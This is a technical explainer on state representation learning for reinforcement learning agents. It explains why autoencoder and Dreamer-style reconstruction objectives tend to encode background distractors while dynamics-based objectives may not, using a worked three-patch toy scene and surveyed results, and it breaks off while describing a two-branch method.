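# Why reconstruction-based state representations encode distractors, and when dynamics-based objectives avoid them

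## The scene, the state and the training objectives compared

State representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns an agent's raw sensor data into a short vector of numbers from which the agent can choose its actions. The agent may be a robot arm, a car or a video game character, and the sensor is usually a camera. The raw image at one time step is called the observation. A neural network called the encoder turns it into the vector, which is called the latent, or state representation. Much of the research concerns what information the latent contains. An encoder trained to reconstruct the image tends to fill the latent with scenery, while one trained on the effects of actions tends to keep the things the agent moves. Both tendencies have exceptions, some of them important.

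The case for a short state vector starts from the fact that an image contains far more numbers than are needed to describe the task. *S-RL Toolbox* (Raffin, Hill and colleagues, 2018) provides simulated robot tasks with images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 pixels each. Two numbers are enough to describe the simplest task, in which a small car drives to a fixed target. Six are enough for the hardest, in which a robot arm presses a button that changes place between episodes (runs of the task from start to reset). A learner that works from the pixels has to discover those few numbers by trial and error, and trials on a real machine are expensive. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Botteghi, Poel and Brune, 2022) points out that it is impractical to let a robot hit obstacles many times before it learns to steer round them.

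A good latent should also remain useful when the scenery changes. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car in a busy city. To drive well, it needs to track the positions and speeds of other vehicles, the traffic lights and the pedestrians. Its camera also picks up the colour of the buildings and the kind of trees along the road, which don't help with driving. If the latent holds only the information needed for driving, a driving policy trained in two cities is more likely to work in a third.

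In symbols, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ at time $t$, the encoder $f$ computes the latent $z_t = f(o_t)$, and a policy $\pi$, the rule by which the agent acts, picks the action $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The environment then returns a reward $R_t$, a single number that grades the result. The agent learns the policy that brings the largest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. (A single still image cannot show speed, so many systems feed the encoder a few recent frames. The argument is the same either way.)

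Reward alone can train an encoder, but it provides little information. It measures how good a decision was without indicating a better one, and in many tasks rewards are rare. Researchers therefore add a second training objective that needs no reward, or train the encoder on that objective alone.

### Four losses

An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder that tries to rebuild the image from the latent:

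$$L_{\text{AE}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{dec}(z_t) - o_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared errors over all pixels. The encoder and decoder learn together. The formula doesn't include actions, so video of the scene recorded with the agent's controls disconnected would work equally well as training data.

An inverse model $h$ looks at the latents before and after a step and predicts which action the agent took in between:

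$$L_{\text{inv}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

The error propagates back through $h$ into the encoder, which learns to encode the information $h$ uses for its prediction. When the agent has a small set of discrete actions, the model outputs a probability for each and is trained with cross-entropy loss instead of squared error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) used this version for agents in the video games Doom and Super Mario Bros.

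A forward model $g$ runs the other way, from the current latent and the action to what comes next. It comes in two versions. One decodes the prediction into an image and compares it with the next observation:

$$L_{\text{pix}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathrm{dec}(g(z_t, a_t)) - o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

The other never returns to pixels and compares the prediction with the next latent:

$$L_{\text{lat}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

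Models that predict latents are now called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) is a current example. Its encoder, with about 5 million parameters, compresses each image into 192 numbers, and a predictor about twice that size forecasts the 192 numbers for the next image. *LeWorldModel* adds a second term to the loss because $L_{\text{lat}}$ alone permits collapse, in which every image gets the same latent and prediction becomes trivially perfect.

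The most important difference between these formulas is the target. In $L_{\text{AE}}$ and $L_{\text{pix}}$, the target is a camera image, so every pixel counts towards the error whatever the encoder does. In $L_{\text{inv}}$, the target is the action, which is a handful of numbers at most. In $L_{\text{lat}}$, the encoder produces its own target, so it can lower the error by leaving out whatever is hard to predict.

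Many working systems mix these ingredients. Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn by practising inside a learned model of their environment, is the important case. Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, writes out its objective, to be maximised, as

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \big[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) + \ln p(R_t \mid s_t) - \mathrm{KL}_t\big]$$

where $s_t$ is Dreamer's latent, computed from the current image together with the previous latent and action. The last term is a penalty that grows as $s_t$ departs from what the previous latent and action predicted. So there is a forward model in it. But the first term, with the usual Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, is the squared pixel error of an autoencoder under another name, and the camera still sets its target. For the question of distractors Dreamer belongs with the reconstruction methods.

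### The original claim

*S-RL Toolbox*, by Raffin and colleagues, summarizes a contrast between the objectives that has been well known in the field for years. An autoencoder will usually reconstruct anything "salient enough", including distractors (features irrelevant to the task) and things that never move. Forward and inverse models instead focus on the dynamics, and usually encode the position of the controlled robot but not a goal that the robot's actions do not move.

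The paper does not derive this claim, which appears to summarize experience, though its robot experiments partly support it. It does not define "salient enough", except to remark later that autoencoders miss objects that are too small, even when the task depends on them. It also groups forward and inverse models together, although their losses have quite different targets.

*State Representation Learning for Control* (Lesort, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018), an earlier survey with several of the same authors, similarly argues that predicting the next state requires understanding the object under control, so forward models can learn representations of controllable factors. In support, it reports an argument from Pathak and colleagues, who had built a curiosity-driven agent and did not want it to stare forever at leaves moving in the breeze. They reasoned that because their network only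 had to predict the action, it had "no incentive" to represent variation that does not affect the agent.

But that network was an inverse model, and it shaped the feature space in which the system's forward model made its predictions. Without the inverse model, only the first half of the argument remains, which is a reason for the latent to include the robot but not for it to exclude the wallpaper.

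The claim still appears, mostly in its more cautious form. Echchahed and Castro write that reconstruction often fails by preserving unnecessary detail when the relevant features occupy a small part of the image, and that inverse models focus on what the agent controls. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) goes further and describes inverse models as filtering out moving clouds and flickering backgrounds.

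### Control and relevance

Controllability and relevance are separate properties that are easy to confuse. Something in the scene is controllable if the agent's actions change it, and exogenous if it evolves independently of them. It is relevant if it affects the reward or the best action, and irrelevant otherwise. *Denoised MDPs* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) illustrates all four combinations with a domestic scene in which somebody opens a curtain to let in as much sunlight as possible.

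| | Relevant | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Controllable** | the curtain | a bird outside, which the moving curtain scares away |
| **Exogenous** | the weather | a plane crossing the sky |

On this grid, Raffin and colleagues' robot is controllable and relevant, their distractors are irrelevant, and their goal is exogenous but relevant. According to Wang and colleagues, reconstruction keeps all four cells because the latent has to account for the entire image. This holds if the latent has enough dimensions to encode the entire image. With fewer dimensions, the reconstruction loss determines which contents take priority.

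Some factors affect reward but are outside the agent's control, and how much they matter depends on the task. The weather affects how bright the room gets, but opening the curtain is the best action in any weather, so the agent can choose it from a latent that omits the weather. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, an exogenous factor is safe to drop if it doesn't affect the controllable part of the state and only adds to or subtracts from the reward. A traffic light can't be dropped, because it changes what the driver should do. In *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023) therefore want the policy to see everything that influences reward, directly or indirectly, whether or not the agent controls it.

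Pathak and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2017. They divided the sources of change in an image into things the agent controls, things it does not control but that can affect it, such as another driver's car, and things it does not control and that cannot affect it, such as moving leaves. They wrote that a good feature space should cover the first two. But their training loss measures only how well the features predict the agent's action, and it is not obvious whether that is enough to make the features represent the other car.

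Some methods assume that everything exogenous is irrelevant to the task. *CF-JEPA* (2026) splits the latent into a part that actions influence and a part that they do not, assumes that visual distractors fall into the second, and plans with only the first. According to the paper, this works for distractors such as extraneous background pixels but fails for anything that interferes with the task directly, such as an object blocking the view.

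### Reading a latent with a probe

A latent is a row of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can tell by looking whether the robot's position is in it. The standard test is a probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects latents for images where the true value $y$ of some quantity is known, and trains a small model to predict $y$ from $z$. The simplest is linear:

$$\hat{y} = W z + c$$

If the predictions are good on images the probe has not seen, the latent contained the quantity. Maes and colleagues ran this test on Push-T, a task where the agent pushes a block into a target pose. Linear probes on their 192-number latent gave predictions that correlated with the true values at 0.974 for the agent's location, 0.986 for the block's location and 0.902 for the block's angle. Using a small neural network as the probe raised the correlation for the angle to 0.990, so the latent did contain the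 angle, but a weighted sum could not fully recover it.

Probes detect unwanted content just as well as useful content. *Learning Agent States for Latent Action Modeling* (2026) examines LAPO, a method that infers what an agent did from video without action labels, and reports that a linear probe recovers up to 79% of the background's pattern of change from the vector meant to represent the action. A decoder trained on a frozen encoder works as a probe for the whole image. Anything it can reconstruct was either in the latent or the same in every training image.

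Raffin and colleagues use two related measures that need less computation. The first is the highest absolute correlation, from 0 to 1, between each true quantity and any single number in the latent. The second finds an image's nearest neighbours in latent space and measures how far apart the true states are, so lower values are better.

A successful probe does not show that the policy uses the quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes this point about neural networks in general, and adds that a failed probe is ambiguous because the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it. A probe also finds only what somebody thought to look for. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a critical review of the technique, concludes that probes are better for comparing how easily a property can be extracted than for judging a representation's quality in absolute terms. Comparing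 two training objectives on the same images requires only the relative kind of statement.

### A scene small enough to solve by hand

Experiments with neural networks show what an encoder kept in a particular run. A scene simple enough to work out each of the four losses by hand helps explain why. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) comes close with its "dot world", a white canvas of 64 by 64 pixels on which the action moves one dot and, in some versions, a second dot moves at random. The scene below keeps the two dots, adds a background and leaves out the geometry.

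The image consists of three patches, each with uniform brightness. Brightness is measured from its average, so it can be negative. Across the dataset, each patch's brightness has variance 1, and the three brightnesses are independent.

| Patch | Pixels | Brightness at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Robot $r$ | 9 | $r' = 0.8r + 0.6a$ |
| Moving distractor $d$ | 400 | a fresh random draw |
| Background $b$ | 5,000 | unchanged until the episode ends, then a fresh draw |

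The action $a$ is also random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and is independent of everything in the current image. The squares of the coefficients 0.8 and 0.6 add up to 1, which conveniently keeps the robot's variance at 1 from step to step. The robot is controllable, and it is relevant because the reward depends on $r$ alone. The distractor and the background are neither controllable nor relevant, like the plane. They differ only in how they change over time. The distractor's next value is unpredictable, whereas the background's can be predicted perfectly from its current value within an episode. Content that changes little or not at all during an episode, such as the background, is called a slow feature. The scene has nothing like the traffic light, which is exogenous but which the agent needs to see.

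The scene uses brightness instead of position to keep the algebra linear. When a real object moves, some pixels darken and others brighten, and in general no weighted sum of pixels tracks its position. When a patch brightens, all its pixel values rise together, so a weighted sum can track its brightness. However, the patches have no shape and never overlap, so the scene can show how a loss tends to change the representation, but not how a particular network will behave on video.

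With a linear encoder and a latent of just one number, everything the encoder can do comes down to three weights:

$$z = w_r r + w_d d + w_b b$$

The best linear probe for the robot then explains a share $w_r^2 / (w_r^2 + w_d^2 + w_b^2)$ of the variance in $r$. This share is one third when the weights are equal and zero when the latent encodes only the background.

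## Why reconstruction keeps whatever accounts for most pixel variation

An autoencoder's loss adds up squared errors over pixels, so leaving something out of the latent increases the loss by whatever pixel error its absence causes. Suppose the latent holds no information about a patch of $n$ pixels whose shared brightness varies from image to image with variance $s^2$. The decoder then does best by always outputting the patch's average brightness, which gives an expected squared error of $n s^2$. This error grows with the patch's area, through $n$, and with its contrast and variability, through $s^2$, but doesn't depend on reward.

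Almost the same formula holds for an object that moves. Take an object of $A$ pixels that is brighter than its surroundings by $c$ and is equally likely to be anywhere in a region of $N$ pixels. If the latent omits its position, the smallest possible error per image is

$$A c^2 \left(1 - \frac{A}{N}\right)$$

or about $A c^2$ for a small object. The decoder reaches this minimum by spreading the object into a smear too faint to see. Drawing it sharply in the wrong place would cost about $2Ac^2$, once for the object that shouldn't be there and once for the one that is missing. This is why objects that the latent omits tend to vanish from reconstructions instead of turning up in the wrong position.

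### The linear case

With a linear encoder and decoder it is possible to work out exactly what the latent keeps. Let $x$ be the image as a list of pixel values, each measured from its average, and let $C = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$ be their covariance matrix. If the latent has $K$ numbers, every reconstruction lies in some $K$-dimensional subspace of the space of images. The best reconstruction within a given subspace is the orthogonal projection $Px$, and its error is

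$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - Px \rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(C) - \mathrm{tr}(PC)$$

The first term is the total variance of the pixels, which the data fix. Minimising the error therefore means choosing the subspace that captures the most variance. Write $v_i$ for the eigenvectors of $C$ and $\lambda_i$ for its eigenvalues, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the images along direction $v_i$. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(PC) = \sum_i \lambda_i \lVert P v_i \rVert^2$$

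Each weight $\lVert P v_i \rVert^2$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to $K$. The weighted sum of variances is largest when the $K$ largest variances have weight 1 and all others have weight 0. The best linear autoencoder is therefore principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the $K$ directions of largest variance.

Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, trace this result to work by Bourlard and Kamp in 1988 and to a matrix theorem of 1936. They also point out that the loss determines only the subspace. Any invertible mixing of the $K$ numbers gives the same error, because the decoder can undo it. A single latent number need not correspond to a single thing in the scene, so a probe should read all $K$ numbers together.

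In the three-patch scene, all the pixels in a patch brighten together, so each patch contributes one direction of variation. The variance along that direction equals the number of pixels in the patch, which is 5,000 for the background, 400 for the distractor and 9 for the robot. Every other direction has zero variance.

| Numbers in the latent | What it holds | Remaining error (of 5,409) | Share of the robot's variance a linear probe explains |
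|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | background | 409 | 0 |
| 2 | background, distractor | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | background, distractor, robot | 0 | 1 |

An autoencoder with two numbers reproduces 99.83% of the pixel variance and retains nothing about the robot, the only relevant patch. For a latent of one number, the loss can be written in terms of the three encoder weights:

$$L_{\text{AE}} = 5409 - \frac{9 w_r^2 + 400 w_d^2 + 5000 w_b^2}{w_r^2 + w_d^2 + w_b^2}$$

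Encoding only the robot gives a loss of 5,400, weighting the robot and background equally gives 3,606, and encoding only the background gives 409. For encoding only the robot to give the lowest loss, the robot's brightness would have to vary about 24 times as widely as the background's.

### Objects that never change

Raffin and colleagues include static objects among the things that autoencoders reconstruct, but an object that looks the same in every training image takes up no room in the latent. The eigenvalues measure variation across the images, and such an object has none. Kunin and colleagues prove that giving a linear autoencoder bias terms (constants added to its outputs) is equivalent to subtracting the average image from the data first. The decoder's bias supplies the object, so the latent needs no information about it. A clear table in the reconstruction is therefore no evidence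 that the latent encodes the table.

The toy scene's background contributes to pixel variance because it changes between episodes. If all the training images came from a single episode, the background's variance would be zero and the distractor would account for the most variance. Similarly, if a robot is bolted down in front of one wall, with constant light and a fixed camera, its latent can leave out the wall. If the robot works in a hundred rooms or the camera shakes, the wall accounts for a large share of the variance.

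This exemption only covers conditions seen in training. If the wall never changes during training, its pixels add a constant to the latent, which the decoder's bias can cancel, so the reconstruction loss doesn't constrain the encoder's weights on those pixels. Repainting the wall after training can therefore shift the latent.

### The mechanism in photographs

Whether high-variance content is useful depends on the images and the task. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) stated the mechanism in general form and tested it on image classification. Their theorem gives the best linear encoder when its latent feeds two linear outputs, one that reconstructs the image and one that predicts its label, for every relative weighting of the two losses. With all the weight on the labels, the solution is ordinary least-squares regression,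 and with all the weight on reconstruction it is PCA. The two goals agree only if the $K$ directions that explain the most pixel variance are also the ones that matter for the labels.

To see how far they disagree in practice, they used TinyImagenet, a standard collection of small photographs. They projected every image onto the top directions, which together explain 90% of the pixel variance, and trained a classifier on the result. It reached 45% test accuracy. A classifier trained on the bottom directions, which account for only 20% of the variance, reached 55%. (The two sets overlap slightly, since the shares add up to more than 100%.)

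Variance is evidently a poor guide to usefulness here. In photographs, the high-variance directions are mostly broad areas of light and dark, while the low-variance ones carry edges and texture, so the test compares coarse content with fine content, not scenery with objects. The paper's comparison between datasets bears more directly on backgrounds. For images without a background, reconstruction and classification were well aligned even when the latent was only a fifth the size of the image. For TinyImagenet, the alignment grew only in proportion to the size of the latent and was complete only when the latent was as large as the image.

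The same ranking determines what an autoencoder learns first. Balestriero and LeCun found that deep autoencoders fit the top directions first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly, because the variances of natural images fall off steeply. In the toy scene, plain gradient descent from small weights learns each patch at a rate proportional to its variance. Even with three numbers in the latent, the robot takes about 556 times as long as the background to appear. By then the loss curve looks flat, because only 0.17% of the original error is left to remove.

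Autoencoders with similarly low reconstruction error can also have very different latents. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of otherwise identical autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. For the same reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. In robot tasks, Raffin and colleagues found that autoencoders with low reconstruction error had discontinuities in their latents that hindered policy learning. In a navigation task whose target changed place between episodes, no latent dimension had a correlation above 0.52 with either of the robot's coordinates, or above 0.24 with either of the target's. A policy trained on that latent averaged a reward of 138.5 per episode, compared with 229.7 for one that received the true positions.

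Corrupting the input can change what an autoencoder learns, but only some kinds of corruption help. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged image and has to output the clean one. Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel makes no difference to the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the latent. The reason is visible in the formula for how much of a direction's variance remains recoverable under noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

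$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda + \sigma^2}$$

This grows with $\lambda$, so the ranking of the directions stays the same. Masking, which hides patches of the image, can change the ranking because the decoder has to infer the hidden parts from the visible ones. It reportedly raises the ImageNet accuracy of masked autoencoders from about 50% to 74%. But the best patch size varied between datasets, and on images of Arabic digits, where the two goals were already well aligned, any mask larger than a single pixel was harmful.

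Masking would not help reconstruction capture the toy robot. Nothing else in the scene predicts the robot's brightness, and its patch is so small that masking leaves few visible pixels to infer it from. Hiding three quarters of the pixels at random reduces the recoverable variance from 9 to 6.75 for the robot, but only from 5,000 to 4,997 for the background.

### When reconstruction is the better choice

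Theory suggests that reconstruction is the worse option only under some conditions. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains an encoder to give two altered copies of the same image similar latents, under a constraint that prevents collapse. In the paper's model, the data have $k$ important components, and the rest are irrelevant noise. The alterations add generic noise plus a second kind of noise that has the same distribution as the irrelevant components, scaled by $\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ corresponds to deliberately scrambling what is known to be irrelevant, for example by swapping backgrounds.

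Reconstruction and joint embedding can both be solved exactly for linear encoders. With enough labelled examples, a supervised learner ignores the irrelevant components, whatever the alterations. Even with unlimited data, each of the two self-supervised methods recovers the important components only if $\alpha$ exceeds that method's threshold. Reconstruction has the lower threshold when the irrelevant components have low variance, and joint embedding has the lower one when their variance is high. If there is just one important component, the dividing line between low and high is that component's own variance.

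For a one-number latent in the toy scene, that line is at 9, far below the 400 of the distractor and the 5,000 of the background. Without any generic noise, the condition for reconstruction to encode the robot works out as

$$\alpha^2 > \frac{5000}{9} - 1 \approx 555$$

Training would have to vary the background's brightness about 24 times as widely as it varies naturally. Joint embedding works with any $\alpha$ above zero, because the robot is then the only thing that is the same in both copies. If the background and the distractor both had variances below 9, reconstruction would encode the robot even without alterations. A large robot arm in front of a plain, evenly lit wall is close to this case.

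The advantage of joint embedding depends on which features differ between the two views. If the views are successive video frames, a still background is the same in both, so models that predict latents can end up encoding it. Alterations can also destroy information the agent needs, as random image shifts sometimes do with small objects.

Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet with increasingly severe pixelation, noise and blur. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. The larger drop for the masked autoencoder is consistent with the theorem, but these corruptions degrade the object as well as the background, so the experiment does not isolate irrelevant content as the theorem does.

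### Small objects that vanish

In many games the most important object is also one of the smallest. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) is the broadest measurement of how well encoders capture such objects. It uses linear probes to test encoders on 22 games where the console's memory contains the true position of every object. Scores are F1 values from 0 to 1.

| Training of the encoder | Small objects (balls, missiles) | The agent itself |
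|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Prediction of the next frame's pixels | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| ST-DIM (no decoder) | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Supervised with true positions | 0.66 | 0.81 |

ST-DIM trains the encoder to recognise which image patches come from consecutive frames. The paper's explanation for the gap is the one derived above, that a model of every pixel is penalised little for missing the few that make up a ball. But the variational autoencoder barely beat random weights on the agent either, so object size can't be the whole reason for its low scores.

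Other projects had the same problem while building agents. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes an autoencoder that reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in Doom, which was irrelevant to the task, but missed road tiles that mattered in a car racing game. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021), reconstructions of Atari frames contained none of the foreground, and most of the latents converged to a single point. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) found that the second version of Dreamer matched or beat its competitors on most of 55 games but fell behind on Video Pinball. They suspect this is because the ball occupies a single pixel.

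Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in the action game Hollow Knight. STORM, a Dreamer-like agent, reconstructed the scenery accurately but left out both the player and the boss. They gave the agent additional features from a network that tracks objects after seeing a handful of annotated frames. On 26 Atari games, the mean score rose from 114.2% to 134.8% of human level. The gain came almost entirely from games where the tracker could find all the important objects (147.7% to 186.2%), while scores on the others hardly changed (80.8% to 83.4%). In Hollow Knight, the agent with the added features learned significantly faster and performed better in most cases. The original STORM could still learn a good policy there, so an agent can succeed at a task even when its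 reconstruction leaves out an important object.

A cleaner test shrinks the object and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) did this in five simulated control tasks, cutting the width of a pole to a twentieth, the size of a ball to a twelfth and the size of a target to a third, among other changes. Its agent uses Dreamer's design but replaces the reconstruction loss with one that matches the latent to the encoder's own image features and keeps those features from duplicating one another. The agent performed about as well as DreamerV3, which has a decoder, on 20 standard tasks, and substantially better on the five tasks with shrunken objects. Adding random image shifts to its training made it considerably worse on those five.

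Some methods keep the pixel loss but change how much each pixel counts. For example, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019) clips the loss so that pixels the model already predicts well stop contributing to the gradient.

Some evidence favours reconstruction. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the image loss from training the latent, scores fell on 51 of the 55 games, and the median score dropped from 1.64 times a professional gamer's to 0.04 times. They did not replace the image loss with another image-based objective, so the experiment shows that images provide information that rewards do not, but not whether pixel error is the best way to extract it. Objectives without a decoder can also favour the wrong features. In the Atari probing results for Boxing, an encoder trained to predict future latents captured the on-screen clock (0.79) but almost none of the boxers' positions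 (0.04 to 0.19). Pixel prediction did poorly on the clock (0.27) and much better on the boxers (0.42 to 0.54), who take up far more of the screen.

### Variational autoencoders, nonlinear decoders and larger latents

Many of these agents use a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a probability distribution over latents instead of a single point. Its loss includes a penalty that grows as this distribution departs from a fixed one. The penalty discourages the encoder from storing information in the latent, but it does not necessarily remove distractors. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, show that the best linear VAE still recovers the principal components, except those with variance below $\sigma^2$, the noise variance that the decoder assumes for each pixel. The latent omits these low-variance directions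 even when it has spare dimensions.

The reason is that encoding a direction of variance $\lambda$ saves $\tfrac{1}{2}(\lambda/\sigma^2 - 1)$ in pixel error and costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\lambda/\sigma^2)$ in penalty. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the toy scene gives:

| Patch | Pixel loss saved | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 2,499.5 | 4.3 |
| Distractor | 199.5 | 3.0 |
| Robot | 4.0 | 1.1 |

Encoding a distractor reduces reconstruction error in proportion to the distractor's variance, but the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that variance, so it hardly discourages encoding large distractors. Raising $\sigma^2$ to 10 eliminates the robot and leaves the other two in place. Multiplying the penalty by 10, as in a β-VAE, has the same effect. Lucas and colleagues found that the assumed noise is also crucial in deep VAEs. Kunin and colleagues prove that plain linear autoencoders have a similar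 cut-off if training penalises large weights.

Dreamer penalizes only the information in a latent that the previous latent and action failed to predict. Encoding a still background therefore incurs the penalty mainly at the start of an episode, but reduces pixel error in every frame.

Nonlinear decoders make a bigger difference, particularly for objects that move. Suppose a 9-pixel robot with a contrast of 1 can occupy any of 100 separate places. A linear autoencoder spreads its position over 99 directions with a variance of just 0.09 each, so the robot ranks even lower than in the toy scene. A nonlinear encoder can compress the position into two coordinates, from which the decoder draws the robot in the right place. This removes almost all of the robot's error using far fewer dimensions, but that error is only 9 units, compared with 5,000 for the background. Balestriero and LeCun prove that,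 given a sufficiently flexible encoder, the linear analysis also describes the start of training with a nonlinear decoder. It therefore still predicts what such a network learns first.

A large enough latent also encodes the robot. In the toy scene, the best three-number latent encodes all three patches, and a linear probe recovers the robot's brightness from it perfectly. But it still contains everything the two-number latent did, because PCA adds directions in order of variance and never removes earlier ones. Balestriero and LeCun also conclude that, for photographs, useful and useless features can coexist if the latent is big enough, and that the size required grows with the image's resolution and the complexity of its background.

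Distractors can still cause problems when the latent is large. If the latent keeps the scale of the pixels, the robot accounts for only 9/5,409 of its variance, so an image's nearest neighbours are images with a similar background, whatever the robot's brightness. The policy has to learn from rewards which parts of the latent to ignore, and a background unlike those in training changes the policy's inputs even if the robot behaves the same way.

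## Ways to make a decoder ignore the background

Many researchers accept that pixel error favours encoding the background and keep the decoder anyway. Every image supplies thousands of targets to learn from, even in a task that gives a reward only once per episode. A decoder also guards against collapse, because it cannot reconstruct different images from identical latents. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that DreamerV3 reconstructs its inputs so that its latents stay informative. Other safeguards can be fragile. DreamerPro, a variant of Dreamer with no decoder, relies on randomly shifted copies of each image. When Morihira and colleagues removed the shifts, it collapsed and did little better than a Dreamer with no image objective.

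A latent trained only to predict reward would leave out too much of what the agent needs to choose actions. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulated humanoid rewarded for moving forward. Its centre of mass is enough to predict the reward, but choosing the next movement may require the pose of the whole body. A latent shaped by one reward may also suit only that reward. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reward loss from training DreamerV2's latent, scores rose on 15 Atari games, fell on 22 and tied on 18. They suggest that latents less tied to past rewards may generalise better.

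On this view, a decoder can keep the pixel loss as long as the part of the latent that the policy uses does not have to encode the background.

### How Dreamer uses its decoder

At each time step, Dreamer's recurrent network combines the previous latent and action into a summary $h_t$. The encoder then combines $h_t$ with the current image to produce $z_t$, which the model also predicts from $h_t$ alone. Together, $h_t$ and $z_t$ form the latent $s_t$, from which the decoder reconstructs the image and other networks predict the reward. The policy learns from imagined sequences, in which the model predicts latents from earlier latents without decoding them into images.

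DreamerV3 minimises

$$L_{\text{pred}} + \max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p]\big) + 0.1\,\max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p)]\big)$$

where $L_{\text{pred}}$ includes the errors in the image and the reward, $p$ is the model's prediction of $z_t$ before it sees the image, and $q$ is the encoder's estimate afterwards. The operator $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop-gradient", tells training to treat a quantity as fixed. The middle term therefore improves the prediction, while the last pushes the encoder towards predictable latents. Neither has any effect while the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Without this allowance, the encoder could make its latents predictable by leaving out the image.

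The last term is the main penalty for storing an unpredictable background, and it has a tenth of the weight. In the three-patch scene, such a penalty hardly discouraged large distractors even at full weight. Hafner and colleagues chose a low weight because earlier models needed retuning for each environment. A strong penalty simplified complex scenes but erased single pixels that mattered in simple ones. A weak penalty preserves those small details, but it also preserves distractors.

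*MuDreamer* (2024) points out that all information about the image has to pass through Dreamer's hidden state, so the forward model has to predict the background along with the robot. Fu and colleagues measured the effect by training Dreamer at half, normal and double size on Cheetah Run, a task in which a simulated animal learns to run. With a plain background, size hardly affected performance. With video behind the animal, all three models did much worse, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones. The task was the same in both cases, so they conclude that the background used the extra capacity.

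On Cheetah Run, where video replaced 83% of the pixels, the normal-sized agent's return fell from 876 to 326 out of a possible 1,000. On Walker Run, where video replaced 63%, the return fell from 728 to 520. Oddly, Dreamer did worse when the backgrounds came from fewer videos, perhaps because it then memorised them.

### The Dreamer line in 2026

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), makes reconstruction a separate first stage. An autoencoder learns to compress video from images with up to 90% of their patches masked, using a loss that combines squared pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity. The autoencoder is then frozen, and a large transformer learns to predict its latents from past latents and actions. Neither actions nor rewards can influence what the frozen latents contain.

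Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it was trained on 2,500 hours of human play, and its larger world model generates imagined experience more slowly than earlier versions. The result is good evidence that pixel reconstruction can support long and difficult tasks, but weak evidence about distractors, because the player can dig up, walk on or build with much of Minecraft's scenery.

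Three papers from March 2026 instead remove Dreamer's decoder: R2-Dreamer by Morihira and colleagues, *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), and *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026). The last of these trains the model to predict the encoder's features for the next image. Its agent outperformed both DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on four tasks from a suite called Rooms, with equal computing budgets and models of 12 million parameters. The name Dreamer therefore now refers to learning from imagined latents, with or without a decoder.

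### Two branches that share the picture

Task Informed Abstractions (TIA), the method of Fu and colleagues, gives the agent two world models. A task branch has the latent $s^+_t$ and a distractor branch has $s^-_t$. Each branch draws a full image, and a learned mask $M_t$, with a value between 0 and 1 at every pixel, blends the drawings:

$$\hat{o}_t = M_t \odot \hat{o}^+_t + (1 - M_t) \odot \hat{o}^-_t$$

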